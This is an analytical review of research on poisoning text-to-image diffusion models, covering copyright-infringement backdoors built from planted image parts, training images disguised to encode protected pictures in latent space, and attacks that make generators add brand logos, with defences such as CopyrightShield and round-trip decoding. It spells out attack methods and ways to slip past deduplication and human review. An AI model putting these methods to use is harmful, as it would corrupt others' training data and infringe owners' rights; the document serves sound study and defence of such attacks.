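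The clearest problem with the cut-off appears in an example that Wang and colleagues use to support it. They compared a Getty Images photograph with an output of Stability AI's model, both taken from the photo agency's lawsuit against the company. The pair scores 0.47, which they regard as a sign that 0.5 is a reasonable value, but by their own rule the output is not a copy. Lowering the cut-off to 0.47 would include it, but would also include the average Pokémon and its nearest neighbour. It seems unlikely that any single number suits both collections.

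Other studies criticize relying on one score for a whole picture. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) found such scores less reliable when a generator reuses only part of a picture. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) adds that SSCD can miss fine differences in layout and style, and often gives the best few candidates nearly equal scores. A whole-picture score is weakest when some parts match exactly and the rest do not, and a model that assembles a picture from parts may well produce this result by getting only the coat and the lantern right. *SolidMark* (2025) objects to counting every output above a single threshold, because outputs scoring 0.51 and 0.95 each count as one copy and the total does not show how the scores are distributed.

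### Does a stronger model make the attack easier?

Wang and colleagues named their paper after the claim that it does. Their reasoning is that the attack needs a model that can combine many elements from one prompt, and better models are better at this. To test it, they ran the attack on five versions of Stable Diffusion with planted pictures at 10% of the data:

| Version | CIR, Pokémon | CIR, Midjourney | First copy, Pokémon (pass) | First copy, Midjourney (pass) |
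|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% | 53.4 | 50.7 |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% | 51.9 | 44.1 |

The rate climbs from version 1.1 to 1.4 and dips slightly at 1.5. Versions with higher rates also start producing copies earlier in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the dip to 1.5 being a little less capable than 1.4, but the study they cite for this is a benchmark of language models.

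A larger problem is that the five versions are stages in the training of one design. They have the same architecture and number of weights, and each later version continues the training of an earlier one. They also copy mostly the same pictures. Majhi and Bagchi found that the 0.5 rule flags 39 memorized pictures for version 1.4 and 40 for version 1.5, with 36 in common. The experiment therefore shows that a longer-trained Stable Diffusion is easier to attack, but it is weak evidence about models with another architecture or more weights.

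Even within the series, something other than skill may affect the rate. On the Pokémon pictures, the rate more than doubled between versions 1.2 and 1.3. According to CompVis's model card, this is also when training began to omit the caption for one example in ten, to improve guidance. Guidance strengthens copying, so this change might explain part of the jump.

A variant of the attack provides better evidence for the role of composition. Wang and colleagues cut up a few extra, unprotected pictures in the same way and added the results to the training data to teach the model to combine parts. With six such pictures, the CIR for the Pokémon targets rose from 33% to 66%. For the Midjourney targets, it rose from 48% to 70% with four pictures and to 67% with six. The model's limited ability to combine parts had evidently made the attack less effective. But if an attacker can teach that ability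 with a few dozen more planted pictures, a weaker model offers less protection than the paper's title implies.

### Several parts in each planted picture

The attack is weakest when few of the planted pictures reach the training run, and it failed completely when only six out of 118 did. An attacker who plants pictures on the web can't count on all of them getting through. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this weakness in *ME* (short for "multi-element") by putting more than one part of the copyrighted picture into each planted picture. The attacker picks parts that don't overlap, and the inpainting model paints one scene around all of them.

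A picture with two or three parts of the original looks more like the original, which makes it easier to detect. For the version with three parts, Yang and colleagues therefore applied a discrete cosine transform to the pictures. This rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry the overall shapes and shading to fine ones that carry edges and texture. They kept only the fine patterns, so the parts lose much of their ordinary appearance but keep their detail.

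They compared the methods on Midjourney targets, with 500 clean pictures each time:

| Planted pictures | CIR, one part each (SilentBadDiffusion) | CIR, two parts each (ME) | CIR, three filtered parts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 38.30% | 67.82% | 60.67% |
| 59 | 15.35% | 84.33% | 69.26% |
| 36 | 13.94% | 54.40% | 45.37% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 0.23% | 12.73% |

Two parts per picture worked much better than one, except with six planted pictures, where only the filtered version produced copies at a useful rate. The bottom row also suggests that the outcome depends on more than the planted share. Six pictures among 500 is 1.2%, the same share as the 118 among 10,000 that gave Wang and colleagues a CIR of 16%. But six pictures with one part each barely cover every part once, so the attack also seems to need a minimum number of examples per part. The rates are fairly noisy. ME did better with 59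 planted pictures than with 118, for no obvious reason.

The filtered pictures are less well disguised than intended. Their closest match to the target scored 0.47 on average, against 0.41 for ME and 0.43 for the original method, so the extra part raised the similarity more than the filter lowered it. All three averages are still below 0.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter reduces visual fidelity, and the filtering might be easier for a person looking through the dataset to spot than for SSCD to detect.

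They also needed new test data, because The Pokémon Company had sent a takedown notice for the Pokémon set. One replacement, DiffusionDB, consists of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion. The original attack reached a CIR of 51% on it with 15% planted, compared with 17% on a second new set made with a different generator. The 51% result is less impressive than it sounds, since Stable Diffusion can presumably reproduce its own pictures easily.

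Many pictures were poor targets. The attack did far worse when Yang and colleagues tried it on emoji, characters from the manga *Naruto* and photographs of birds. Some parts were too large to hide in another scene, and others were too small for the model to learn. The failures clustered in a narrow range of part sizes, so an attacker could screen pictures by part size beforehand. This hardly hinders a copyright owner with thousands of pictures, but the attack may not work for someone who wants a model to copy one particular picture.

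### Finding the planted pictures afterwards

CopyrightShield, the defence that Guo and colleagues designed against SilentBadDiffusion, starts from a copy that the model has already produced. The defender has the training data, the trigger prompt and the copied output. A segmentation program outlines each part that the prompt names. The defender then estimates how much every training example contributed to those parts, a technique called data attribution. In simplified form, the score of training example i is

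τᵢ = ∇f · Δθᵢ

where f is the SSCD similarity between the copied output and the training picture, computed only inside the outlines. ∇f is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to increase that similarity, and Δθᵢ is an estimate of how example i moved them. The score is high if the example pushed the model towards the copy. Because the method ignores everything outside the outlines, the new scenery around a part no longer disguises it.

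With 10% of the Pokémon data planted, the method found 60% of the planted pictures, and 77% of the pictures it flagged were planted. In a set of 842 clean and 94 planted pictures, it would catch about 56 planted ones, miss 38 and wrongly flag 17 clean ones. With the Midjourney targets, its precision rose to 88%, but it found slightly fewer of the planted pictures, 57%. The best of the general attribution methods that Guo and colleagues tried found 49% and 48%, respectively.

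Because so many planted pictures go undetected, the defence also adds a penalty to the retraining loss that weakens the link between flagged pictures and their captions, in proportion to the pictures' scores. Together, detection and the penalty cut the CIR from 65% to 31% for the Pokémon targets and from 52% to 22% for the Midjourney targets, while image quality stayed about the same. In the Pokémon test, detection alone left a CIR of 52%, and the penalty alone left 59%. Two general backdoor defences, T2IShield and TERD, left 50% and 45%.

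A rate of 31% is a strange result for a defence, because Wang and colleagues measured 33% with no defence at all. Three teams have now run SilentBadDiffusion on Stable Diffusion 1, and they disagree widely about how well it works:

| Targets and planted share | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 59.3% |
| Pokémon, 10% | 32.9% | 14.6% | 65.0% |
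| Pokémon, 15% | 37.3% | 16.2% | 67.5% |
| Midjourney, 5% | 17.1% | 20.8% | 46.5% |
| Midjourney, 10% | 47.6% | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Midjourney, 15% | 55.2% | 36.5% | 54.4% |

The teams used different targets and training settings, and with only 10 or 20 targets, a few easy ones can shift the average a lot. Because results on nominally the same test varied so widely (15%, 33% and 65%), none of these figures predicts what an attacker would achieve against a particular developer. Comparisons within one team's experiments, such as one part against two or defended against undefended, are more trustworthy.

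CopyrightShield is of little use before a model's release, when nobody yet knows that there is a trigger or what it is, but it is much more helpful after a complaint. It requires the copied picture and the prompt that produced it. To sue, the owner in Wang and colleagues' scenario has to show the picture, and will probably have to explain how they obtained it, which means giving the prompt. The method could then identify the training examples behind the copy, which is a risk for an attacker who planted them.

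Guo and colleagues tested the defence only on this attack, not on ME, whose planted pictures contain several parts. Yang and colleagues tested one existing defence against ME, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which identifies suspicious examples during training and then makes the model unlearn them. They found that all three versions of the attack remained strong, but give the results as scores between 97 and 100 without explaining what the scores measure.

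None of the three teams attacked anything newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out in 2022, and the attack seems not to have been tested on later generators. Other kinds of poisoning do work on newer models. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) taught FLUX to produce logos, for example, though a recognisable logo is easier to plant than a copy of a whole picture. Newer generators follow long descriptions much more faithfully, which should help an attacker whose trigger is a list of parts. But machine-rewritten captions could hinder the attack, because they may change the trigger's wording, for example from "brass lantern" to "old lamp".

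## Training images that look like one picture and encode another

SilentBadDiffusion leaves recognisable pieces of the protected picture in the training images. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by altering harmless pictures so that the image encoder gives almost the same output for them as for a protected picture. For example, a person looking through the training set sees a water bottle, but the model learns from something close to a water bottle with a protected symbol on it.

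### Why the pixels can mislead

A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion trains on encoded images rather than directly on pixels. According to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), developers first train an encoder and a decoder together, freeze them, and then train the generator on the encoder's output. The decoder isn't used again until someone generates a picture, so nobody normally sees what the encoded training images would look like when decoded.

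The encoder turns 786,432 numbers into 16,384, so around any picture there are at least 770,048 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the latent image the same, to a first approximation. The encoder's training ensures that ordinary pictures that look different get different latent images, but it doesn't ensure this for pictures designed to fool the encoder.

The idea is older than today's generators. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes small changes to a picture that make an autoencoder reconstruct a different picture chosen by the attacker. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) made different-looking pictures compress to identical files. Against two of the three neural compressors they tested, this worked every time at the three strongest compression settings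 and never at the weakest ones. Stronger compression seems to make these attacks easier.

### Two goals that pull against each other

To make a disguise, the attacker needs the protected picture x_c, a harmless base picture x_b and the encoder E. A program then adjusts the pixels of the disguise, x_d, to make this sum small:

α D₁(x_b, x_d) + D₂(E(x_c), E(x_d))

D₁ measures how different the disguise looks from the harmless picture by comparing individual pixels and larger structures. D₂ is the distance between the latent images of the disguise and the protected picture. The number α sets the weight of the first goal relative to the second.

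With a small α, the latent images match well, but the protected picture starts to show through. With a large α, the disguise looks convincing, but the model may no longer learn the protected picture from it. The two goals conflict because each position in the latent image mostly describes one patch of the picture, so the easiest way to match the latent image is to make each patch look like the protected picture. Madden and colleagues had the same problem. When their program could change every pixel freely, the picture turned into its target, so they let it change only every third row.

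### What the models reproduced

Lu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with textual inversion, which does not change the model's weights. They trained on three or four disguised images at a time, with no other pictures.

The easiest target was a symbol, the letter A, laid over four photographs of a bottle. The base pictures were the same photographs without the letter, so only a small part of each latent image had to change. After training on the disguised images, the model drew the letter.

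Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* were harder to hide. Lu and colleagues blurred three of the paintings, drew a simple house on each, and used the program to alter the results. A model trained on these pictures drew sunflowers. Training on the pictures before the program altered them did not produce sunflowers, so the blur alone was not responsible. But the disguises stopped working when the houses stood on a white background. The researchers hid their third target, the style of *The Starry Night*, in watercolour versions of the same scenes. When they used an unrelated photograph as the base, the model picked up only part of the style and lost the scene. Except when the target is a small symbol, the harmless picture apparently has to share colours or layout with the protected one.

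DreamBooth, which retrains the model's weights, also reproduced the subjects of five protected pictures from their disguises. The base pictures here were noisy versions of the protected ones, and Lu and colleagues don't report what DreamBooth learns from the noisy versions alone, so this result is less convincing than the sunflower result.

Only one experiment mixed disguised images with clean data. Lu and colleagues took five portraits with a red letter A and disguised them as portraits without it. They added 20 copies of each disguised image to 1,000 clean ones and continued training a face generator that takes no captions. The letter appeared in 3 of 20 generated images. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Simple deduplication would also have removed all but five of the 100 disguised images.

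Apart from that count, Lu and colleagues judged success by eye. They report no SSCD scores or infringement rates, so their results can't be compared with those for SilentBadDiffusion. They also did not measure whether any of the generated sunflowers copied a particular painting. The experiments are good evidence that disguised images can teach a model a symbol, a style or a rough subject, but much weaker evidence that they can teach it to reproduce a whole picture.

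### Decoding the latent image

The decoder that sits idle during training can expose a disguise. If the disguise and the protected picture have nearly the same latent image, they must also decode to nearly the same picture:

D(E(x_d)) ≈ D(E(x_c)) ≈ x_c

D is the decoder. Encoding and then decoding an ordinary picture leaves it almost unchanged, but the disguised bottle comes out with the letter on it.

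An owner who has the protected picture can encode it and search the training set for similar latent images. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this search found every disguise and raised no false alarms. A developer who doesn't know which picture to look for can only measure how much each training picture changes in the round trip, and flag those that change a lot. Lu and colleagues set the threshold just low enough to catch all their disguises, and then tried it on 100 ordinary photographs:

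| Hidden content | Average change in disguises | Ordinary photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0.086 | 42 of 100 |
| Sunflowers | 0.163 | 2 of 100 |
| Style | 0.267 | 0 of 100 |

The ordinary photographs changed by 0.066 on average, only slightly less than the disguised symbols. Symbols, the easiest content to plant, are therefore also the hardest to find with this method. Even the 2% false-alarm rate for sunflowers would mean 3.4 million false alarms among the 170 million high-resolution pictures that CompVis used in a later stage of training the first Stable Diffusion. The larger collection it used earlier would produce many more. A real developer would probably get worse results, because Lu and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the disguises.

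They also tried to evade their own test by adding a penalty for changes in the round trip. The new disguises came back looking the same, but textual inversion could no longer learn the symbol from them. This fits the formula, which implies that a picture that encodes like the protected one cannot also decode to itself unless it looks like the protected one. An attacker might do better by causing false alarms. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes small pixel changes that make a picture come back from the round trip badly altered. Thousands of harmless pictures changed this way could hide a few disguises among the false alarms, although the owner's search would still find the disguises.

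### Cropping, compression and other encoders

Training programs often crop, resize or mirror pictures before encoding them. Lu and colleagues tested only mirroring, which textual inversion applies to half of its training samples. The model still learned the symbol, but it learned the sunflowers poorly until the researchers added a third term to the objective, which made the mirrored disguise match the mirrored painting as well.

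The nearest evidence on cropping and compression comes from tools that protect portraits by altering them so that a personalized model cannot learn the face. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed 5% of a portrait's pixels to scramble the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder. The similarity between generated faces and the real person fell from about 0.67 to 0.09. Light JPEG compression brought it back to 0.66, a slight crop to 0.64, and shrinking and re-enlarging to 0.67, which wiped out the protection.

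Some alterations survive compression at least partly. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested Mist and PhotoGuard, two tools that push a picture's latent image towards a chosen target, much as a disguise does. Compressing and shrinking the protected portraits cut the FID between videos made from them and videos made from untouched portraits from about 275 to 126, so the alterations had weakened but not disappeared. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes alterations that survive compression because they are placed in the coarser patterns that JPEG keeps. Disguises are probably more fragile than these protections, because a disguise has to produce one particular latent image, while a protective tool succeeds if the model learns anything other than the right face.

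A different encoder is a bigger obstacle. In *Location Matters*, protection made for Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked just as well on version 1.5, whose encoder is closely related. On SDXL, which has a retrained encoder, the face similarity was 0.56, though most of the generated images had no detectable face. Madden and colleagues built pictures to collide in one compressor. Over 89% of them also collided in its close relative, but none did in a compressor of another design. *VOID* (2026) reports that alterations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 still spoil the output of FLUX models, but the effect is mainly shifted colours and distorted content, which is far from making FLUX draw a chosen picture.

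An attacker in 2024 could make a good guess at a generator's encoder, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5, according to *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024). Developers have since adopted different encoders. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, lists several, and Black Forest Labs (2025) released another with its FLUX.2 generator. One design in the survey, Wan-Image, keeps 49,152 numbers for a 512-by-512-pixel picture, three times as many as Stable Diffusion, which probably makes it harder to disguise one picture as another. Generators that work directly on pixels have no encoder to attack, but latent models, which do use one, remain the standard for large systems, according to *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

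### Can an inspection rule out access?

In US copyright law, an owner has to show that the accused had access to the work. Lu and colleagues use their disguises to argue that looking through the training pictures cannot settle this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Inspectors look for access by searching the training set for pictures that look like the protected work.
2. If they find none, they conclude that the developer had no access to it.
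3. A training set can contain disguises of the work without containing anything that looks like it.
4. A model trained on those disguises can still reproduce the work.

The inspectors' conclusion can therefore be wrong. Lu and colleagues illustrate the first premise with *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit by artists that a US court allowed to proceed after a search found their pictures in LAION-5B.

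The third premise is the weakest, because the sunflower disguises had blurred copies of the paintings in the background, which a careful inspector might notice. The bottles satisfy the premise much better, and one good example is enough, since the argument only has to show that failing to find a work in the training data proves little about access. Finding the work is still good evidence of access.

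Lu and colleagues propose a broader test, which they call acknowledgment. A training picture would count as acknowledging a protected work if their latent images were similar enough, whatever the picture looked like. Pictures could pass this test by coincidence. If two tourists photograph the same tower from the same spot, their photographs may have similar latent images even though neither tourist has seen the other's. Decoding the latent images doesn't help, because both decode to the tower. Access is supposed to show that the later work could have come from the earlier one, which similarity alone can't do.

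A simpler reply is that the disguised file is itself a copy. Its maker had to put the protected picture through the encoder and adjust the disguise until its encoding matched, and anyone with the public decoder can recover an approximation of the picture. A JPEG file can also be a copy of a picture, even though its bytes don't look like one. If this is right, a developer who trained on disguises had access to the protected picture in the ordinary sense, and the inspectors missed it because they used the wrong method.

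Whatever is specific to the protected picture must come from the disguise, because the decoder was trained on pictures in general and returns ordinary ones almost unchanged. This would not necessarily hold for a specially built decoder, which could turn any file into any picture. It is harder to say how much of the protected picture has to come back before the file counts as a copy. The answer might well differ between a decoded letter A and a decoded blur of sunflowers.

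### What each attacker has to know

Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker in SilentBadDiffusion needs no access to the training process. The planted pictures visibly contain parts of the copyrighted image, so any encoder good enough for ordinary pictures will preserve those parts. Encoding and decoding the planted pictures gives back the same pictures, so the round-trip test can't detect them. The attack depends on the captions rather than on a particular encoder. Someone who disguises one picture as another, by contrast, has to know the exact encoder and roughly how the developer crops and resizes pictures.

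Captions would also matter to a disguise if the developer trained on captioned pictures, which Lu and colleagues did not test. A captioning program working from the pixels would describe the house, so the model might learn to draw sunflowers when someone asks for a house. Nightshade works in a similar way, using pictures altered so that the model encodes them like a different concept. Shan and colleagues found that it still succeeded more than 72% of the time when the pictures were built with one model and used on another. But a rough match is enough for Nightshade, which only has to make the model draw some cow, while a disguise has to encode one particular picture.

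Disguises are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to hide its own use of protected pictures than to an outsider. The developer knows the encoder and can turn off cropping. Lu and colleagues also warn that a company could collect disguises by accident, but these would work only if their maker had guessed the company's encoder. As future work, they suggest cutting a protected picture up and hiding the pieces in several disguises. This would leave no visible lantern for a reviewer to recognise, but would still require knowing the encoder.

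## Making a generator add logos nobody asked for

Attackers do not need to disguise a logo as they would a protected picture, because ordinary photographs are full of logos. Generators also draw some logos without any attack. According to *CIDER* (2025), leading models often draw specific brands when given generic prompts, for example by putting an Apple logo on a laptop. Researchers therefore have to check how often an unpoisoned model draws a logo before they attribute the logo to an attack.

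### Brands tied to everyday words

In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) imagined a fast-food chain that pays a technology company to add its branding to any picture whose prompt contains the word "burger". They built this backdoor in three ways, using "burger", "coffee" and "drink" as triggers for McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. The simplest version leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a few lines of code to find the trigger in the user's prompt and insert the brand name before the prompt reaches the model. The second version retrains the text encoder on 250 photographs of each brand, captioned simply as coffee, burgers or drinks, so that "coffee" comes to mean Starbucks. The third retrains the main image network on the same photographs.

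On Stable Diffusion, an automatic classifier labelled 47% of the pictures as the brand when the attack added code, 88% when it retrained the text encoder and 76% when it retrained the image network. The increases that Vice and colleagues report imply a rate of about 14% for the unmodified model. A captioning program named the brand much less often, in 12%, 39% and 25% of the pictures respectively. The classifier's only options were the plain object, the brand and neither, so it may have counted a cup in Starbucks colours that had no legible logo. The program's captions had to be as short as the prompts, which left little room for brand names. The true rates are probably in between.

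In all three versions the attacker supplies the finished model or the software around it. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes an attack that needs only training pictures. The researchers collected 125 pictures with clear Pepsi branding, changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions, and duplicated the pictures to make 500. They mixed these with 100,000 ordinary captioned pictures, for a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mixture. The share of generated pictures with an easily recognisable Pepsi logo was 3.4% after four passes through the data, 29.0% after six and 54.8% after ten. So few planted pictures were enough because hardly any others had "cola" in their captions. However, deduplication would have removed three quarters of the planted pictures, and the model may well have been able to produce the Pepsi logo before fine-tuning.

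### Patterns that appear more often than in the data

A model can even draw a planted pattern more often than one would expect from its training data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on photographs from ten categories, including garbage trucks. They stamped a small black-and-white square on 10% of the photographs from the other nine categories and changed the captions of those stamped photographs to "A photo of a garbage truck". They did not alter the photographs of real garbage trucks.

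When prompted for a garbage truck, the model included the square in 73.4% of its pictures. In 54% of all pictures, the square appeared with the wrong object, as it had in training. Another 19.4% showed a proper garbage truck with the square on it, a combination that appeared in no training picture. The model had learned to associate the square with the caption, independently of the objects it had appeared on.

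Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. A rise from 10% to 73% sounds dramatic, but the 10% is a share of the photographs of other things. For someone who asks for a garbage truck, the relevant figure is the share of stamped pictures among those with the garbage truck caption, and an appendix gives the formula:

pₜ = p × Nₒ / (p × Nₒ + Nₜ)

Here p is the 10%, Nₜ is the number of real garbage trucks and Nₒ is the number of photographs of other things. With ten kinds of about equal size, Nₒ is nine times Nₜ, so pₜ is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The rise from 47% to 73% in the model is still a clear increase.

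Guidance probably causes part of the amplification, because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes one prompt's pictures, which here included the square. Stronger guidance did increase the amplification. The effect also occurred when every caption matched its picture, which is closer to what an advertiser would do.

### An object that no caption mentions

All these methods depend on the user typing a particular word, but *Silent Branding Attack*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues, does not. In a small initial experiment, the researchers fine-tuned generators such as SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that described everything except the toy. When they then used plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy kept appearing in the pictures.

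This happens because the network reduces its training loss by predicting what each picture contains, and the caption helps with the things it names. If some captions mention a campfire and others don't, the network learns to draw a campfire when the word appears. The toy is in every picture but no caption names it, so the network learns to predict it in every picture. DreamBooth avoids this by naming the subject in the captions.

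A generator can also learn to add unrequested content by accident. Getty Images' watermark has appeared in Stable Diffusion's output because it was on so many training pictures. An advertiser doing this deliberately will do better with a logo than with a toy, since a logo fits on almost any surface and is much easier to overlook.

### Learning, placing and blending the logo

Jang and colleagues automated the work, so the attacker needs only the original pictures and some examples of the logo. The attacker first uses DreamBooth to train SDXL to draw the logo. The researchers used eight invented logos and six real ones, including Meta's and NVIDIA's, that SDXL could not already draw. For an invented logo, they used the generator FLUX to turn a single image into 20 to 30 pictures of the logo on backpacks and other objects.

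The second stage finds a place for the logo. The program makes several slight changes to the whole picture, each time with the instruction that it contains a logo. The changes are too small to alter the layout, but a logo gradually appears where the model can most easily fit one. A detector then searches for anything that looks like a logo, and another program compares each result with the reference. The position depends on the logo's design. On one tarot card, NVIDIA's logo became a crown, while other logos appeared on the chair. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a language model that accepts pictures, where to put the logo, but its suggestions often failed because it picked places such as animal fur, where the generator could not draw a logo properly.

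In the last stage the program returns to the original picture and repaints only the chosen spot. A style adapter keeps a yellow logo from appearing in a black-and-white picture. The program then enlarges the spot and sharpens the logo's details. If the detector still can't recognise the logo after several attempts, the program discards the picture. This often happened with smooth, empty scenes such as snowfields, where a logo either failed to form or stood out too much.

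The resulting training picture actually contains the logo. Unlike the disguised pictures of Lu and colleagues, it doesn't depend on a particular encoder and should survive ordinary compression.

### How often the logo appears

The tests used two datasets. One consisted of 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney, standing in for the large, high-quality collections that people use to improve a model in general. The other was a set of 78 tarot cards for teaching a model their style. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with a LoRA adapter, generated 100 pictures per logo from new prompts that did not mention a logo, and counted those in which their detector found it. This share is the logo inclusion rate (LIR). The results are averages over the eight invented logos:

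| Training pictures with the logo | LIR, Midjourney | LIR, tarot | First logo, Midjourney (pass) | First logo, tarot (pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% | 28.0 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% | 19.5 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% | 10.4 | 28.0 |

The last two columns come from a rougher check, in which the researchers generated four pictures after each pass and noted when the first logo appeared. They measured the LIR after 20 passes for the Midjourney pictures and 50 for the tarot cards. With a quarter of the pictures poisoned, the first logo took more passes than that to appear on average, so a developer who trains briefly on such a set might see few logos or none.

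A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in its data would put the logo in 25%, 50% and 100% of its pictures. The actual rates are about half that or less, so there is no amplification here. One likely reason is that the model tends to produce the logo with or without a prompt, which leaves hardly any difference for guidance to exaggerate. Another may be that the logo changes its size, position and colours to blend into each scene, while the square in Pan and colleagues' experiment looked the same every time.

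The detector also makes mistakes. People and GPT-4o checked pictures in which it had found the logo and agreed with it in 85% of cases, which would reduce the 45% to about 38%. They did not check the pictures in which it had found nothing, and Jang and colleagues say the detector can miss highly stylised logos, so the true rate could also be higher.

The poisoned models' pictures still matched their prompts about as well as those from a model trained on the original Midjourney set (0.313 against 0.314 on a standard measure), and they reproduced the tarot style nearly as closely as before.

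The attack also worked on other generators. With every training picture poisoned, the LIR on the Midjourney set was 28% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45% for SDXL and 24% for FLUX. On the tarot cards it was 45%, 40% and 34%. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly because their designs and picture sizes differ, so FLUX's lower figures don't establish that newer generators resist the attack better. The figures also show no consistent trend with model quality, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 was well below SDXL on one dataset and above it on the other. The researchers noticed that the logos FLUX drew were clearer and blended in more naturally.

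### Adding a trigger

An attacker who uses a trigger needs far fewer poisoned pictures. Jang and colleagues tried two triggers on the Midjourney set. In one test they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures only, and in another they put the logo only on pictures of backpacks.

| Poisoning rate | LIR, "4K, high quality" | LIR, "backpack" | LIR, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
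| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% | not tested |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | not tested |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% | not tested |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 10.5% |

With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the backpack version did slightly better than the trigger-free attack did with every picture poisoned. The 5% is apparently a share of the whole training set, or about 150 of 3,000 pictures. As with the garbage trucks, the share among pictures of backpacks matters more, and the paper does not give it. If nearly all the backpacks in the set had the logo, the LIR of 48.5% would be well below the share of training backpacks with the logo. The LIR is presumably a share of only the pictures whose prompts mention a backpack. Other prompts would be unlikely to produce the logo.

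The other trigger is more worrying because many people habitually add phrases like "4K, high quality" to prompts for any kind of picture. An attacker who uses such a phrase reaches many of the people that a trigger-free attack would reach, with a twentieth as many pictures. Rewriting the captions would defeat this attack.

New captions might also weaken the trigger-free version, which relies on captions that don't mention the logo. If a captioning program wrote "a backpack with a small red emblem", the model could learn to draw the logo mainly when a prompt asks for an emblem. Jang and colleagues did not test this, and a captioning program may often overlook a logo that people also overlook.

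### From one model to the next

People share generated images, and others train models on them. To test whether a logo could spread this way, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on unfiltered images from a poisoned one. In four trials, the poisoned model's logo inclusion rate (LIR) was 51%, 48%, 43% and 18%. The second model's LIR in the same trials was 43%, 41%, 35% and 7%.

In the first three trials, more than four fifths of the effect survived, although the attacker had no contact with the second model. These rates are surprisingly high, because the LIR was only 26% when half of the original training pictures had a logo, but around 40% after training on a set of outputs in which about half had one. The researchers attribute this to the different logos in the two experiments. Another possible reason is that a poisoned model tends to draw the logo in forms that are easy for such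 models to learn.

The fourth trial suggests that the effect fades quickly once it is weak. The second model also trained only on the first model's output. On the open web, such pictures would be mixed with a huge number of others, so it is much more plausible that the effect would pass from model to model through small fine-tuning sets that people build from a favourite model's pictures.

### Who could carry this out

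Without a trigger, reaching an LIR of even 10% took a training set with the logo in a quarter of its pictures. A quarter of the high-resolution pictures used to train the first Stable Diffusion would be more than 42 million. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $1,000 worth of expired domains would give an attacker control of less than 1% of a dataset. A trigger-free attack on a web crawl is therefore out of reach at poisoning rates close to those in these experiments.

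When the victim downloads a finished dataset, however, the attacker can put the logo in every picture. For a style such as the tarot cards, that takes only 78 pictures. Jang and colleagues had this situation in mind, and both of their datasets came from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an edited version of an existing dataset. The attacker could also train an adapter on the poisoned dataset and share that instead.

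Anyone who has the original dataset can compare it with the edited version and see exactly what changed, because the poisoned pictures are nearly identical to the originals except where the logo is. The experiments did not examine this weakness. An attacker can avoid it by starting from pictures that nobody else has.

The researchers also favored pictures in which a logo is easier to hide. For the Midjourney set, they ranked 10,000 random pictures by visual complexity and gave priority to the most complex. A dataset of product photographs on white backgrounds would be much harder to poison discreetly.

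It's unclear how much a brand would gain. The main results concern invented logos, which were a fair test because the models had not been trained on them. A famous logo would be worth more to an advertiser, and generators have already learned many of them, so it should take less training to make them produce one. But a famous logo would also be easier for a reviewer to notice.

### Checking pictures one at a time, or together

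Jang and colleagues tested whether a careful developer would catch the poisoned pictures by showing people 25 of them mixed with 25 originals, one at a time. They told the participants that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures, and asked them to reject any that were unsuitable for training and say why. The participants marked between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures as manipulated, originals about as often as poisoned ones. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, flagged about 6% of the poisoned pictures and a similar share of the originals. Both the participants and GPT-4o easily caught pictures in which the researchers had pasted the logo at a random place.

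All 25 poisoned pictures had the same logo, so it appeared in half the pictures participants saw. Some participants may have noticed it and not considered it important, since the questions were about each picture's quality and naturalness, not what the pictures had in common.

Checking pictures one at a time can't do much better, because nothing is wrong with any one of them. Deduplication misses them too, because no two are alike. The evidence is that an unfamiliar logo repeats across unrelated scenes.

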